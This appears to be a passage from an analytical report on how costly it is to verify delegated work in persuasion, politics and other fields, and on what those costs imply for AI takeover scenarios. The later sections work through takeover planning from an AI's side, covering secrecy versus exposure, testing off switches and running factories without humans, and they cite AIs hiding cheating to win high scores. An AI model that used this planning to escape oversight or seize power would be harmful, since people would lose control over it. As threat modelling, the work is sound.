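If the client wants to change the opinion of a whole population, it needs a controlled trial. It shows a message to one randomly chosen group, shows nothing to another, and asks both the same question. The two groups will differ a little by chance even if the message does nothing, so the trial has to be large enough for a real effect to stand out. The number of people needed in each group is:

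n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of people who agree without the message, and d is the shift the client wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. For a shift of 2 percentage points from 50%, n is about 9,800. For a shift of 0.5 points, it is about 157,000, because detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes 16 times as many people.

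At £12 an hour, a five-minute survey costs the client £1 per person. A two-group trial costs about £20,000 to detect a 2-point effect and about £314,000 to detect a half-point effect, which can decide a close election.

The client can run a smaller trial by also asking participants the question beforehand, because most of the variation between people comes from opinions they already held. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.9, the trial needs only about a fifth as many people. This works in a survey, but in a secret ballot the client can't link anyone's vote to an earlier answer.

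### Can experts judge a message by reading it?

Paying a political consultant to read the message would be much cheaper than running a trial. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers used a survey experiment with 23,167 people to measure the effects of 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, including student debt and border security. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

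Both groups did barely better than guessing. Members of the public expected larger effects than the practitioners did, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Although 91% of the practitioners said they worked directly on messages, neither experience nor expertise in an issue helped. The measured effects were uncertain because each message had fewer than 400 answers, and this could make good predictions look worse than they were. But the same uncertainty applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain why the practitioners had so little advantage.

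There is some evidence that experts can do better than this. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. A client relying on experts would probably expect too much from the messages it bought, even if the experts ranked them fairly well.

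### Testing adverts before using them

Campaigns increasingly run trials of their adverts. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses all 146 experiments that left-leaning American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests adverts. The experiments covered 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. On average, seeing an advert once shifted people's stated vote by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidential one, and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Some of the researchers work for Swayable, which benefits if testing looks worthwhile, but they analysed the complete archive, so nobody could leave out disappointing results.

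The adverts' effects differed from each other by even less. In the 2020 presidential race, the standard deviation of their true effects was 0.3 points. By the formula above, telling an average advert from one 0.3 points better would take about 436,000 people per group, nearly as many as in the whole archive. Yet the researchers' simulations suggest that campaigns should spend over 10% of their media budget on tests.

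These two findings are compatible because a campaign can gain from choosing better adverts on average, even if it can't be sure which one is best. Suppose it tests ten adverts on about 1,100 people each, and their true effects average 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the smaller 2020 races. Chance error in each result would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, three times that of the true effects. Even so, the advert that tested best would on average be about 0.24 points better than a random choice, so the same spending on airtime would persuade a fifth more people.

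However, the campaign would greatly overestimate that advert's effect, measuring about 3.6 points on average when the true effect was about 1.4. If a client paid its supplier according to the measured effect, most of the payment would therefore reflect chance.

Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as a negative tone, new facts or testimonials predicted an advert's effect, and found that what worked changed from one election to the next. A client therefore can't rely on general rules from old trials and has to pay for new trials each time.

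### Results outside the survey

A survey trial usually measures opinion minutes after someone sees a message, but the client cares about what people do weeks later, after they have also seen everyone else's messages. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reviewed 40 field experiments with real campaigns and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. It also reported nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and again found an average effect of zero.

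"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" found persuasion in only two situations. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. In the second, a campaign contacted people long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. A supplier could therefore honestly measure and report a real effect that would be gone by election day. Because the average effect was zero, a client who sees no effect can't tell whether it hired a good canvasser or a bad one. Some campaigns may still have persuaded voters, since an effect of half a percentage point is easy to miss.

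Companies have the same trouble measuring how advertising affects sales. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large field experiments in which American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on online advertising. The median confidence interval for the return on that money was more than 100 percentage points wide. A 100-point interval centred on a 10% profit would run from a 40% loss to a 60% profit.

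An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why with a typical campaign. A retailer spends 14 cents on each person and keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit, so it needs 35 cents of extra sales per person to earn a 25% return. But people spend $7 on average over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. With that much variation, detecting a 35-cent increase at the same error rates as before takes about 720,000 people per group. Telling a 25% return from breaking even means detecting a difference of only 7 cents, which takes about 18 million per group. The problem resembles finding a small average profit in a volatile market.

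The retailers in these experiments knew who had seen the adverts and what each person then bought. A client without that data would have to work from total sales, which also change with the weather and competitors' prices. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A new product is probably easier to test, because it has few existing sales that could mask the effect of the adverts.

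### AI against professional persuaders

Long conversations have larger effects than adverts, and their effects are easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

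The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group shifted opinion compared with the control chat, and how much further the AI models shifted it.

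| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but their improvement could have been due to chance. The AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to a person's message length and writing speed.

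The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion faded within five to ten months. Among participants who replied to a follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift.

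The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour. If every conversation took the median time, 14 minutes for policy and 10 for the charity, paying participants for the conversations alone cost roughly £50,000. That excludes the surveys, the human persuaders and the tournament, which took another 9,475 conversations. Checking whether the effects lasted cost little extra money but took months.

Checking a single supplier costs less. The 975 policy conversations with canvassers were enough to estimate their effect to within about 1.5 points. A canvasser earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for 14 minutes, while the participant's time cost £2.80, so the checking ratio (participant cost divided by canvasser cost) was about 0.09. If an AI's side of the conversation cost 3 pence, the ratio would be above 90.

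Trials like these can compare types of supplier but are poor at comparing individuals. Each debater held about 18 conversations, and the researchers estimated that persuaders of the same type differed by only about 0.7 points. A client could therefore learn that debaters persuade better than ordinary people, but not which debater to hire.

Counting a persuader's factual claims is probably easier than running a trial, but it may not be a reliable substitute. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the differences in average effect. This pattern describes group averages, however, and a supplier who knew the client was counting could add claims that convince nobody. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

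The participants did not know their persuaders, had volunteered for paid studies, and had little at stake. Within those limits, the results suggest that current AI systems can persuade people in text conversation without help. An AI is more likely to need help with persuasion that depends on meeting someone in person or on years of trust, which these experiments did not test.

### Simulated respondents

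A client could have an AI model simulate survey participants instead of paying real ones. In the best-known test, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

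Other results are less encouraging. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of 156 psychology and management experiments, where the correlation was about 0.5. The models overestimated effect sizes in both sets. In the larger set, they reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from the original studies, but they also produced a significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where the human participants had shown none.

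Those two figures would make the check almost useless. If half of a supplier's messages worked, and the simulation passed 81% of the good ones and 83% of the bad ones, 51% of the accepted messages would be bad, compared with 50% if the client accepted everything. Each figure is the worst or best across several models, so a particular model could do better. Some of the original studies may also have been too small to detect real effects.

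The correlation of 0.85 may also not hold for a client comparing ten adverts for the same candidate. It comes from experiments on many different subjects, where some messages have obviously larger effects than others. The effects of adverts for one candidate differ much less, so ranking them is harder.

Simulating particular people works worse than simulating averages. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies in which researchers built an AI copy of each participant from their earlier answers to over 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the copies' answers and the people's own was only 0.20. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 391 British people who had changed or kept their opinions after reading comments on Reddit. Given each person's real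 starting opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in one direction, though some made much larger errors than others. But no model could work out the starting opinions itself, so a client would have to survey real people to get them.

The answers also depend on which model the client uses and how the client asks. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found that models got the direction of several effects right, but the size varied from model to model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites work in which small changes to the format of the instructions dramatically changed the results. A client could get almost any result by trying enough formats, much as a supplier of trading strategies can by trying enough rules.

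Hullman and colleagues favour combining simulated answers with a smaller sample of real ones. The client measures the simulation's error on the real people, then corrects the simulated results by that amount. Under explicit assumptions, this removes the bias. With a very large simulated sample, the number of real people needed falls by a fraction of about the square of the correlation between individuals' simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, but a correlation of 0.20 reduces it by 4%, and the 2-point trial still needs about 9,400 people per group.

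Simulating an audience may still help an AI discard confusing messages before it pays for a trial. But an AI that needs help with persuasion because it misunderstands people would simulate them poorly.

### A strategy runs once

A political strategy is a plan for getting a decision out of many people, some of whom are working against it. The client can test individual messages but not the whole plan, because the election happens only once.

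In April 2017 Theresa May, the British prime minister, called an early election with a lead of around 20 points in some polls. In June her party's share of the vote rose by more than five points, but the party lost its majority in Parliament. Commentators have variously blamed the manifesto's unpopular plan for social care, her manner while campaigning, and an opposition campaign that went better than almost anyone had expected. These all happened within about seven weeks. Someone who had recommended the early election could argue that the strategy was sound but the manifesto ruined it, and nobody can test that claim by rerunning the campaign without the manifesto.

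Political opponents also react to a strategy, whereas a pump doesn't react to an engineer's tests. A rival party reads the same polls as the client and changes its message. A strategy's past success is therefore weak evidence that it will work again, and the client can't collect many results under the same conditions.

An AI would need results from many contests to judge a political strategist's skill by wins and losses. Suppose a strategist raises a client's chance of winning an evenly matched contest from 50% to 60%, which would be a remarkable skill. Detecting that effect at the usual error rates takes about 194 contests, or nearly 40 years at five contests a year. The record could also be misleading, because strategists with good reputations can choose candidates who were going to win anyway.

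The client could ask other experts whether the strategy looks sound, but experts have a poor record of forecasting politics. Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he concluded that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Later forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters" who were consistently more accurate than their peers. The questions in those tournaments mostly had clear answers and concerned events within a year or so. Judging whether a strategy will work is different because it also requires estimating what would happen without it.

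A client can check a strategist more easily by asking for dated predictions about individual people. If the strategist predicts how each of 12 committee members will vote next month, the client gets 12 results in a month instead of one in four years. These results test whether she understands the committee, but not whether her plan would change anyone's vote. The client could also pay for acts instead of plans, such as a signed letter of support from a named official, and accept the risk that the letters don't lead to a victory.

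### What each check costs

The figures for a shift in opinion assume that each respondent costs £1 and answers once.

| Step | One person's act | Shift in opinion | Political strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to believe | This person did this, and the persuader was the reason | The message changes minds, and the change will last | The plan will bring about the outcome |
| Cheapest useful check | See whether the act happened | A controlled trial | Score the strategist's dated predictions, which doesn't test the plan |
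| Money | Almost nothing | About £20,000 to detect 2 points, £314,000 to detect half a point | Little for the predictions, but no sum buys a second election |
| Feedback delay | Minutes to weeks | Days for the first effect, months to see whether it lasts | Months to years, and often no clear answer |
| Expertise | Almost none | Statistics and survey design | Political judgement, on which experts often disagree |
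| Exposure | High, because the person can report the approach | Low for an ordinary message in a paid survey | High, because the only full trial is the real attempt |
| False acceptance | Close to zero for the act, unknown for the reason | 2.5% of worthless messages | Unknown |
| False rejection | 80% after one attempt, if a good persuader succeeds one time in five | 20% of messages with the effect the trial was built to detect | Unknown |
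| Room for the supplier to cheat | Small if the client can see the act itself | Small if the client runs the trial, large if the supplier does | Very large, because he can always blame something else |

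## What the comparison implies for takeover scenarios

An AI can check some work for a hundred-thousandth of what the work cost, but other checks cost 30 times as much as the work and take almost two years. Whether the expensive checks would stop a takeover depends on which work the plan needs, how the pieces fit together and whether anybody resists.

### The domains side by side

The table lists two pieces of work from each domain, one easy to check and one hard to check. The ratios use the example prices from the domain sections, plus an assumed price of $150 for the DNA.

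| Piece of work | Cheapest adequate check | Checking ratio | Feedback delay | Expertise | Exposure | Main failure the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: working exploit | Run it on a copy | 0.00005 | Seconds | Little | Low | The real target has protections that the copy lacks |
| Cyber: suspected flaw | Try to build a demonstration | About 11, in time | Minutes to hours | Much the same as finding flaws | Low | A convincing fake |
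| Finance: completed transfer | Look up the balance | 0.00001 | Seconds to days | Almost none | Low | Somebody freezes or reverses it later |
| Finance: trading strategy | Measure returns after delivery | Close to 0 if the trades are simulated | About 8 years at a Sharpe ratio of 1 | Statistics and some knowledge of trading | Low | A rare disaster that hasn't happened yet |
| Engineering: program with a thorough test suite | Run the tests | Close to 0 | Minutes | Little | Low | Faults in cases nobody tested |
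| Engineering: new pump | Run about 300 of them | 0.03 for an order of 10,000, 300 for one | Six weeks | Enough to plan a realistic trial | Higher | The test pumps differ from the ones in use |
| Biology: DNA sequence | Pay a second laboratory to read it | About 0.1 | A day or two | Almost none | Some | The cells don't make the protein |
| Biology: laboratory protocol | Pay a skilled laboratory to follow it | About 30 for a $1,000 protocol | 90 weeks on average in the cancer project | Skilled staff | High | A design flaw that every repeat copies |
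| Persuasion: one person's act | See whether it happened | Close to 0 | Minutes to weeks | Almost none | High | The person is only pretending to cooperate |
| Persuasion: political strategy | None for the plan itself | No figure | Months to years | Judgement on which experts disagree | High | The plan succeeded by luck |

The ratios can differ more within a domain than between domains. The ratio for a suspected flaw is about 200,000 times the ratio for a working exploit, although one is in time and the other in money. The ratio for the DNA check is only about 10,000 times the ratio for the bank transfer. The pump's ratio changes by a factor of 10,000 depending only on how many pumps the client orders.

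Calling an AI "weak in biology" isn't very informative. Such an AI could safely order a DNA sequence, but it would struggle to check a protocol it bought. An analyst should judge each piece of work separately. The domains still matter, because a client can get a lot done in cyber, finance and software using only work that is easy to check, whereas in biology and politics such work is usually a small part of what the client wants.

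The ranking also depends on which column matters most to the analyst. A trading strategy has a very low checking ratio, but the client may wait eight years to learn whether it works. It is quick to check whether one person did what they were asked, but asking them may reveal the project.

### A plan with five steps

Suppose a plan needs five pieces of work and fails if any of them is bad. If each accepted item has a probability s of being bad, and the items are independent, the chance that all n are good is:

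(1 − s)^n

In the transcript example, 2.4% of the items the careful reviewer accepted were bad, compared with 42.4% for the careless reviewer. The chance that five accepted items are all good is about 0.89 with the careful reviewer and 0.06 with the careless one.

A real plan would mix steps that are easy to check with steps that are hard to check. If three easy steps have a bad share of 2.4% and two hard ones have 42.4%, the chance that all five are good is about 0.31. Making the three easy steps perfect would raise that chance only to 0.33, so the client should spend its effort on the two hard ones.

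The client could also accept several items for each step, if one good item is enough. With two per step, the careless reviewer's plan has a 0.37 chance of success, and with five per step it has a 0.93 chance. This works for spare keys, because a bad key does no harm next to a good one, but not for conflicting legal opinions, because the client wouldn't know which to follow. Extra items also don't help when all the suppliers make the same mistake. If that happens in one step out of ten, the chance of completing five steps can't exceed 0.59, however many items the client accepts.

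Repeats help even more. If the client finds out immediately that an item is bad and can order another, it can keep going until it has five good ones. Each good item costs about $368 with either reviewer, so the whole plan costs about $1,840. The careless reviewer does no lasting harm here, because the client discovers the bad items she missed when it uses them.

Both methods stop working at a step that allows only one try. The table assumes independent errors throughout.

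| Plan | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted item per step | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Two accepted items per step, and one good one is enough | Above 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Failures show immediately, and the client can reorder | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| The same, but one step allows a single try | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| The same, but nobody can check the work for that step | 0.30 | 0.30 |

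The last row is 0.30 because only 30% of the work on offer is good, and the client cannot improve on that rate.

Extra attempts also increase the risk of discovery. Suppose each delivered item has a 1% chance of revealing the project. The careful plan needs about 17 deliveries, which lowers its chance of success from 0.89 to 0.75. The plan with the careless reviewer and five accepted items per step needs about 50, which lowers its chance from 0.93 to 0.56. A client that needs secrecy would therefore do better to check carefully than to rely on extra deliveries.

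Bad items can also spoil later work. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt describes groups of AIs that he set to work on machine learning projects. He is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Sometimes one AI cheated and produced a method that didn't do what he had asked, and the others kept building on it. This is one researcher's recollection, but it is what the calculation would predict for a plan with no checks between steps.

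### The case that easy checks are enough

An AI could start a takeover with access, money and software, which it can check cheaply, and use them to pay for the harder parts later. At about $70,000 per accepted protocol, ten protocols would cost about $700,000, which a small company could afford. The AI could also pay for 300 pumps, a second laboratory or an honest expert. On this view, a high checking ratio would delay an AI that has money but not stop it.

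Greenblatt goes further and argues that an AI might not need the hardest domains. He thinks it would be enough for AIs to be very good at research and development, including chips, factories, robots and better AI systems. They could build much of the future economy while still being poor at politics. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, compares this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how to handle Parliament.

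AI research is especially important to this argument because an AI that was good at it could train a specialist to fill its own gaps. Greenblatt says much of this research is easy to check. An AI can train a small model and measure whether its error falls, and it can tell when it is halfway to its goal, which mathematicians often can't. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with each other. He thinks decisions about very large experiments are the hardest part to check, because a company gets only a few tries. His median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research around 2031 and be better than humans at every job by about 2033.

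Patel doubts the specialist would be easy to check. Nobody can recreate a trade negotiation or a successful business inside a training environment, so an AI researcher might not know whether it had trained a good negotiator. He points out that OpenAI needed feedback from real use to learn that GPT-4.5 was disappointing. Greenblatt replies that skills usually transfer between tasks, and that a few days of unfamiliar real-world tasks would give some idea of how well a model copes.

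Greenblatt's reply is reasonable for work that the AI can do many times. It is weaker for a single important negotiation, because the specialist is then another supplier whose work the AI can't judge in advance. But if the AI only needs better robots, it may never need such a negotiation.

### The case that takeover needs the hard checks

The other position is that some steps in a takeover are slow, happen only once or face opposition. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, made a version of this argument in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted with replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. The essay criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, first with biological weapons and then with drones. Buterin accepts the scenario's fast AI progress for the sake of argument,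 but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. He considers biology, cyber and persuasion and calls each route to doom "far from a slam-dunk".

Buterin lists defences against airborne disease, such as cleaner indoor air, rapid detection of infections and stronger immune responses. He guesses that together they could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Few buildings have these defences today, but he argues that a world able to build factories at the speed *AI 2027* describes could install them quickly.

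**Cyber.** He expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with the best flaw-finding tools could find the flaws before releasing their software. He admits that many security experts are less optimistic. In 2026, AI found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, so his prediction hasn't come true yet.

**Persuasion.** He proposes that people use their own AI systems to warn them about manipulation. He thinks this would help a lot even if only politicians, officials and programmers had them.

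Buterin argues that an AI that is already powerful may decide not to attack if there is a high chance that the attack would partly fail, though he doesn't claim that these defences would make people safe. Before attacking, the AI would have to believe that every defence would fail, but the defenders are trying to hide what they can do, and it couldn't rehearse the attack without warning them.

Sceptics sometimes describe a related argument as two bullseyes, because to cause a catastrophe an AI has to both want to take over and be capable of it. They expect AIs to have flaws, especially outside the work they were trained for, and they think any takeover plan would include steps that nobody can calculate in advance. The AI would then need experiments, which take time and may reveal the plan. If a weaker AI tries early and fails, people will improve their defences, making the next attempt harder.

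Hiring specialists would answer part of this argument, but an AI client often can't check the results of the steps that nobody can calculate. Supporters of the first position can also reply that companies will train AIs in planning, cyber security and running large organisations, because those skills are valuable in ordinary business.

Governments can also oppose a takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country tried to dominate the world using AI, or seemed likely to lose control of its AI, its rivals could sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. An AI could test its software many times, but it couldn't test how a rival government would respond.

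### Who builds the defences?

Many who replied to Buterin questioned whether people would have defences that an AI hadn't already compromised. The researcher Abram Demski pointed out that, in *AI 2027*, all the best AIs belong to a single coalition. People would rely on these AIs to develop defences, and the coalition could fail to do so or supply bad ones.

This would make the attacking AI's check much easier. It could hardly confirm that an unfamiliar defence had no way of stopping it. But if it had built the defence, it would only need to know about one flaw, which it could have put there itself. Buterin's argument therefore holds only if at least some defenders don't depend on the attacker, as he says. He wants open AI models, local control of physical security and several competing sources of information.

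The researcher Tom Davidson suggested a way to catch this kind of sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the AI's list left out an excellent idea the experts had, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He compared this to the public's difficulty today in telling whether OpenAI's governance decisions are reasonable or sinister. The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought that a company's staff would have more power over their AIs than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company that was united and suspicious, but he expected the leadership to trust its AI.

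They also disagreed about whether a friendly AI six months behind the leader would be too late. Kokotajlo thought it probably would be. Davidson thought six months might be fine, because installing defences and carrying out a physical takeover would both take years.

An AI that relied on other AIs would risk one of them reporting it to humans. Davidson argued that a single AI could expose all the others in return for a deal with humans, who could offer it legal protection. Finnveden replied that humans might not be able to tell which AI was telling the truth. Humans would then have the same problem as an AI that can't check the work it delegates.

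Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario. But he argued that a country with secure computers could avoid a sudden defeat and still lose to a much larger army of robots.

### Where each position is stronger

In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt described five ways that AIs might take over. For each one, the table adds which work would be easy to check, which claim would be hardest to check, and whether the AI could try again. These additions are rough judgements and are not Greenblatt's.

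| Greenblatt's scenario | Work that is easy to check | Hardest claim to check | Can the AI try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs secretly develop a powerful new technology | Software and small experiments | It works outside the laboratory | Often, if the work stays secret |
| AIs use superhuman strategy or persuasion | Single acts by named people | People will go on complying | Sometimes, but each attempt may alert somebody |
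| AIs build an independent industry, then kill most people | Parts that anyone can measure | The industry will keep running without human help | No |
| People gradually give AIs everything they need | Most of it, because people hand over the results | People won't understand in time to stop it | Often |
| Robot armies suddenly seize power | Robots that armies test themselves | The off switches won't work | No |

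The second position is strongest for the independent industry and the robot armies. Greenblatt himself asks whether the industry of an AI that killed most people might "decay into ruin" with nobody left to do the physical work. He also says reliable off switches would be hard to build, because AIs must be unable to tamper with them or block their signals. But an AI couldn't easily be sure it had disabled every switch, because testing one might alert the people who control it. A capability gap in either area could stop a cautious AI, though a reckless one might attack anyway.

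The first position is strongest when people hand over control gradually, which Greenblatt thinks may be the most plausible scenario. Companies would build the factories, armies would test the robots, and the AI wouldn't need to hire anyone secretly. It could wait years for slow results, and a small failure might look like an ordinary fault. The AI might still want to know whether anyone suspected it, which is difficult to check, but it could avoid doing anything unusual until it had far more power than it needed.

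Much of the dispute therefore depends on how long the AI can wait. A 90-week trial isn't a serious obstacle for an AI that can wait ten years, but is far too slow for one that expects a new model to replace it in six months. Greenblatt gives three reasons why an AI might act early: competition from other AIs, fear that humans will get better at stopping it, and impatience. He hopes people can force misaligned AIs to choose between acting early and doing useful safety work. An AI that acts early has less time to check its suppliers, so it is more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

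Greenblatt's account of how a takeover could begin gives another reason to expect mistakes. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he suggests that training may teach AIs to seek high scores and hide their cheating, because companies would punish the cheating they noticed and accidentally reward the rest. An AI that hired other AIs trained this way would get workers with a lot of practice at making bad work look good. He expects such AIs to do very well on work that is easy to check and to be sloppier on everything else, which is where the client would need them most.

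### What would change the prices

**Better simulators.** A good simulator lets the client run a cheap trial without acting in the real world. It would help most with chips, laboratory work and persuasion, but the client would still need some real-world results to confirm the simulator's accuracy.

If automation cut the cost of a laboratory trial by 90%, an accepted protocol would cost about $9,000 instead of $70,000. The time saved would be proportionally smaller.

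**AI reviewers that are better than the supplier** would reduce the need to pay an expert, and could also reduce exposure because the client could run them privately. They would have to catch deliberate deception and avoid sharing the supplier's blind spots.

Defenders don't have to stop any one step completely if they can make checking harder. If they raised the share of accepted work that is bad from 2.4% to 10%, the chance that all five items were good would fall from 0.89 to 0.59. They could do this by using decoys and keeping their protections secret. Laboratories, banks and AI companies could also increase the risk of exposure by asking more questions about who is buying and why.

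The first three changes would also help honest clients, so companies have strong reasons to pay for them. Few people profit from making an attacker's checks harder, so governments may have to pay for that.

### What to record for each scenario

For each scenario, an analyst should write down:

1. Every piece of work that the AI would need from somebody else, priced with the six steps used for the Welsh transcript. Where nobody has measured an error rate, the entry should say "unknown".
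2. The share of work on offer that is good.
3. Whether a failure would show before the next step, and whether the AI could try again.
4. Who would oppose the step, and what they could hide from the AI.
5. How long the AI has, and what sets the deadline.
6. Whether the AI could avoid the step altogether.
7. What evidence would change the entry, and the date of the latest evidence.

In the independent industry scenario, the hardest claim to check is that the factories will keep running without human help. The AI could test this by running one factory that way for a year. If serious breakdowns happen at a constant rate, a year without one shows with 95% confidence only that there are fewer than about three a year. Getting that figure below one every ten years would take about 30 factories running for a year without one. Thirty factories that never called a mechanic would attract attention, so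 exposure would be high. The AI probably couldn't avoid this check unless it kept some people alive and willing to work. If a company publicly ran a factory for several years with no human repairs, the analyst should lower their estimate of how hard this check is.
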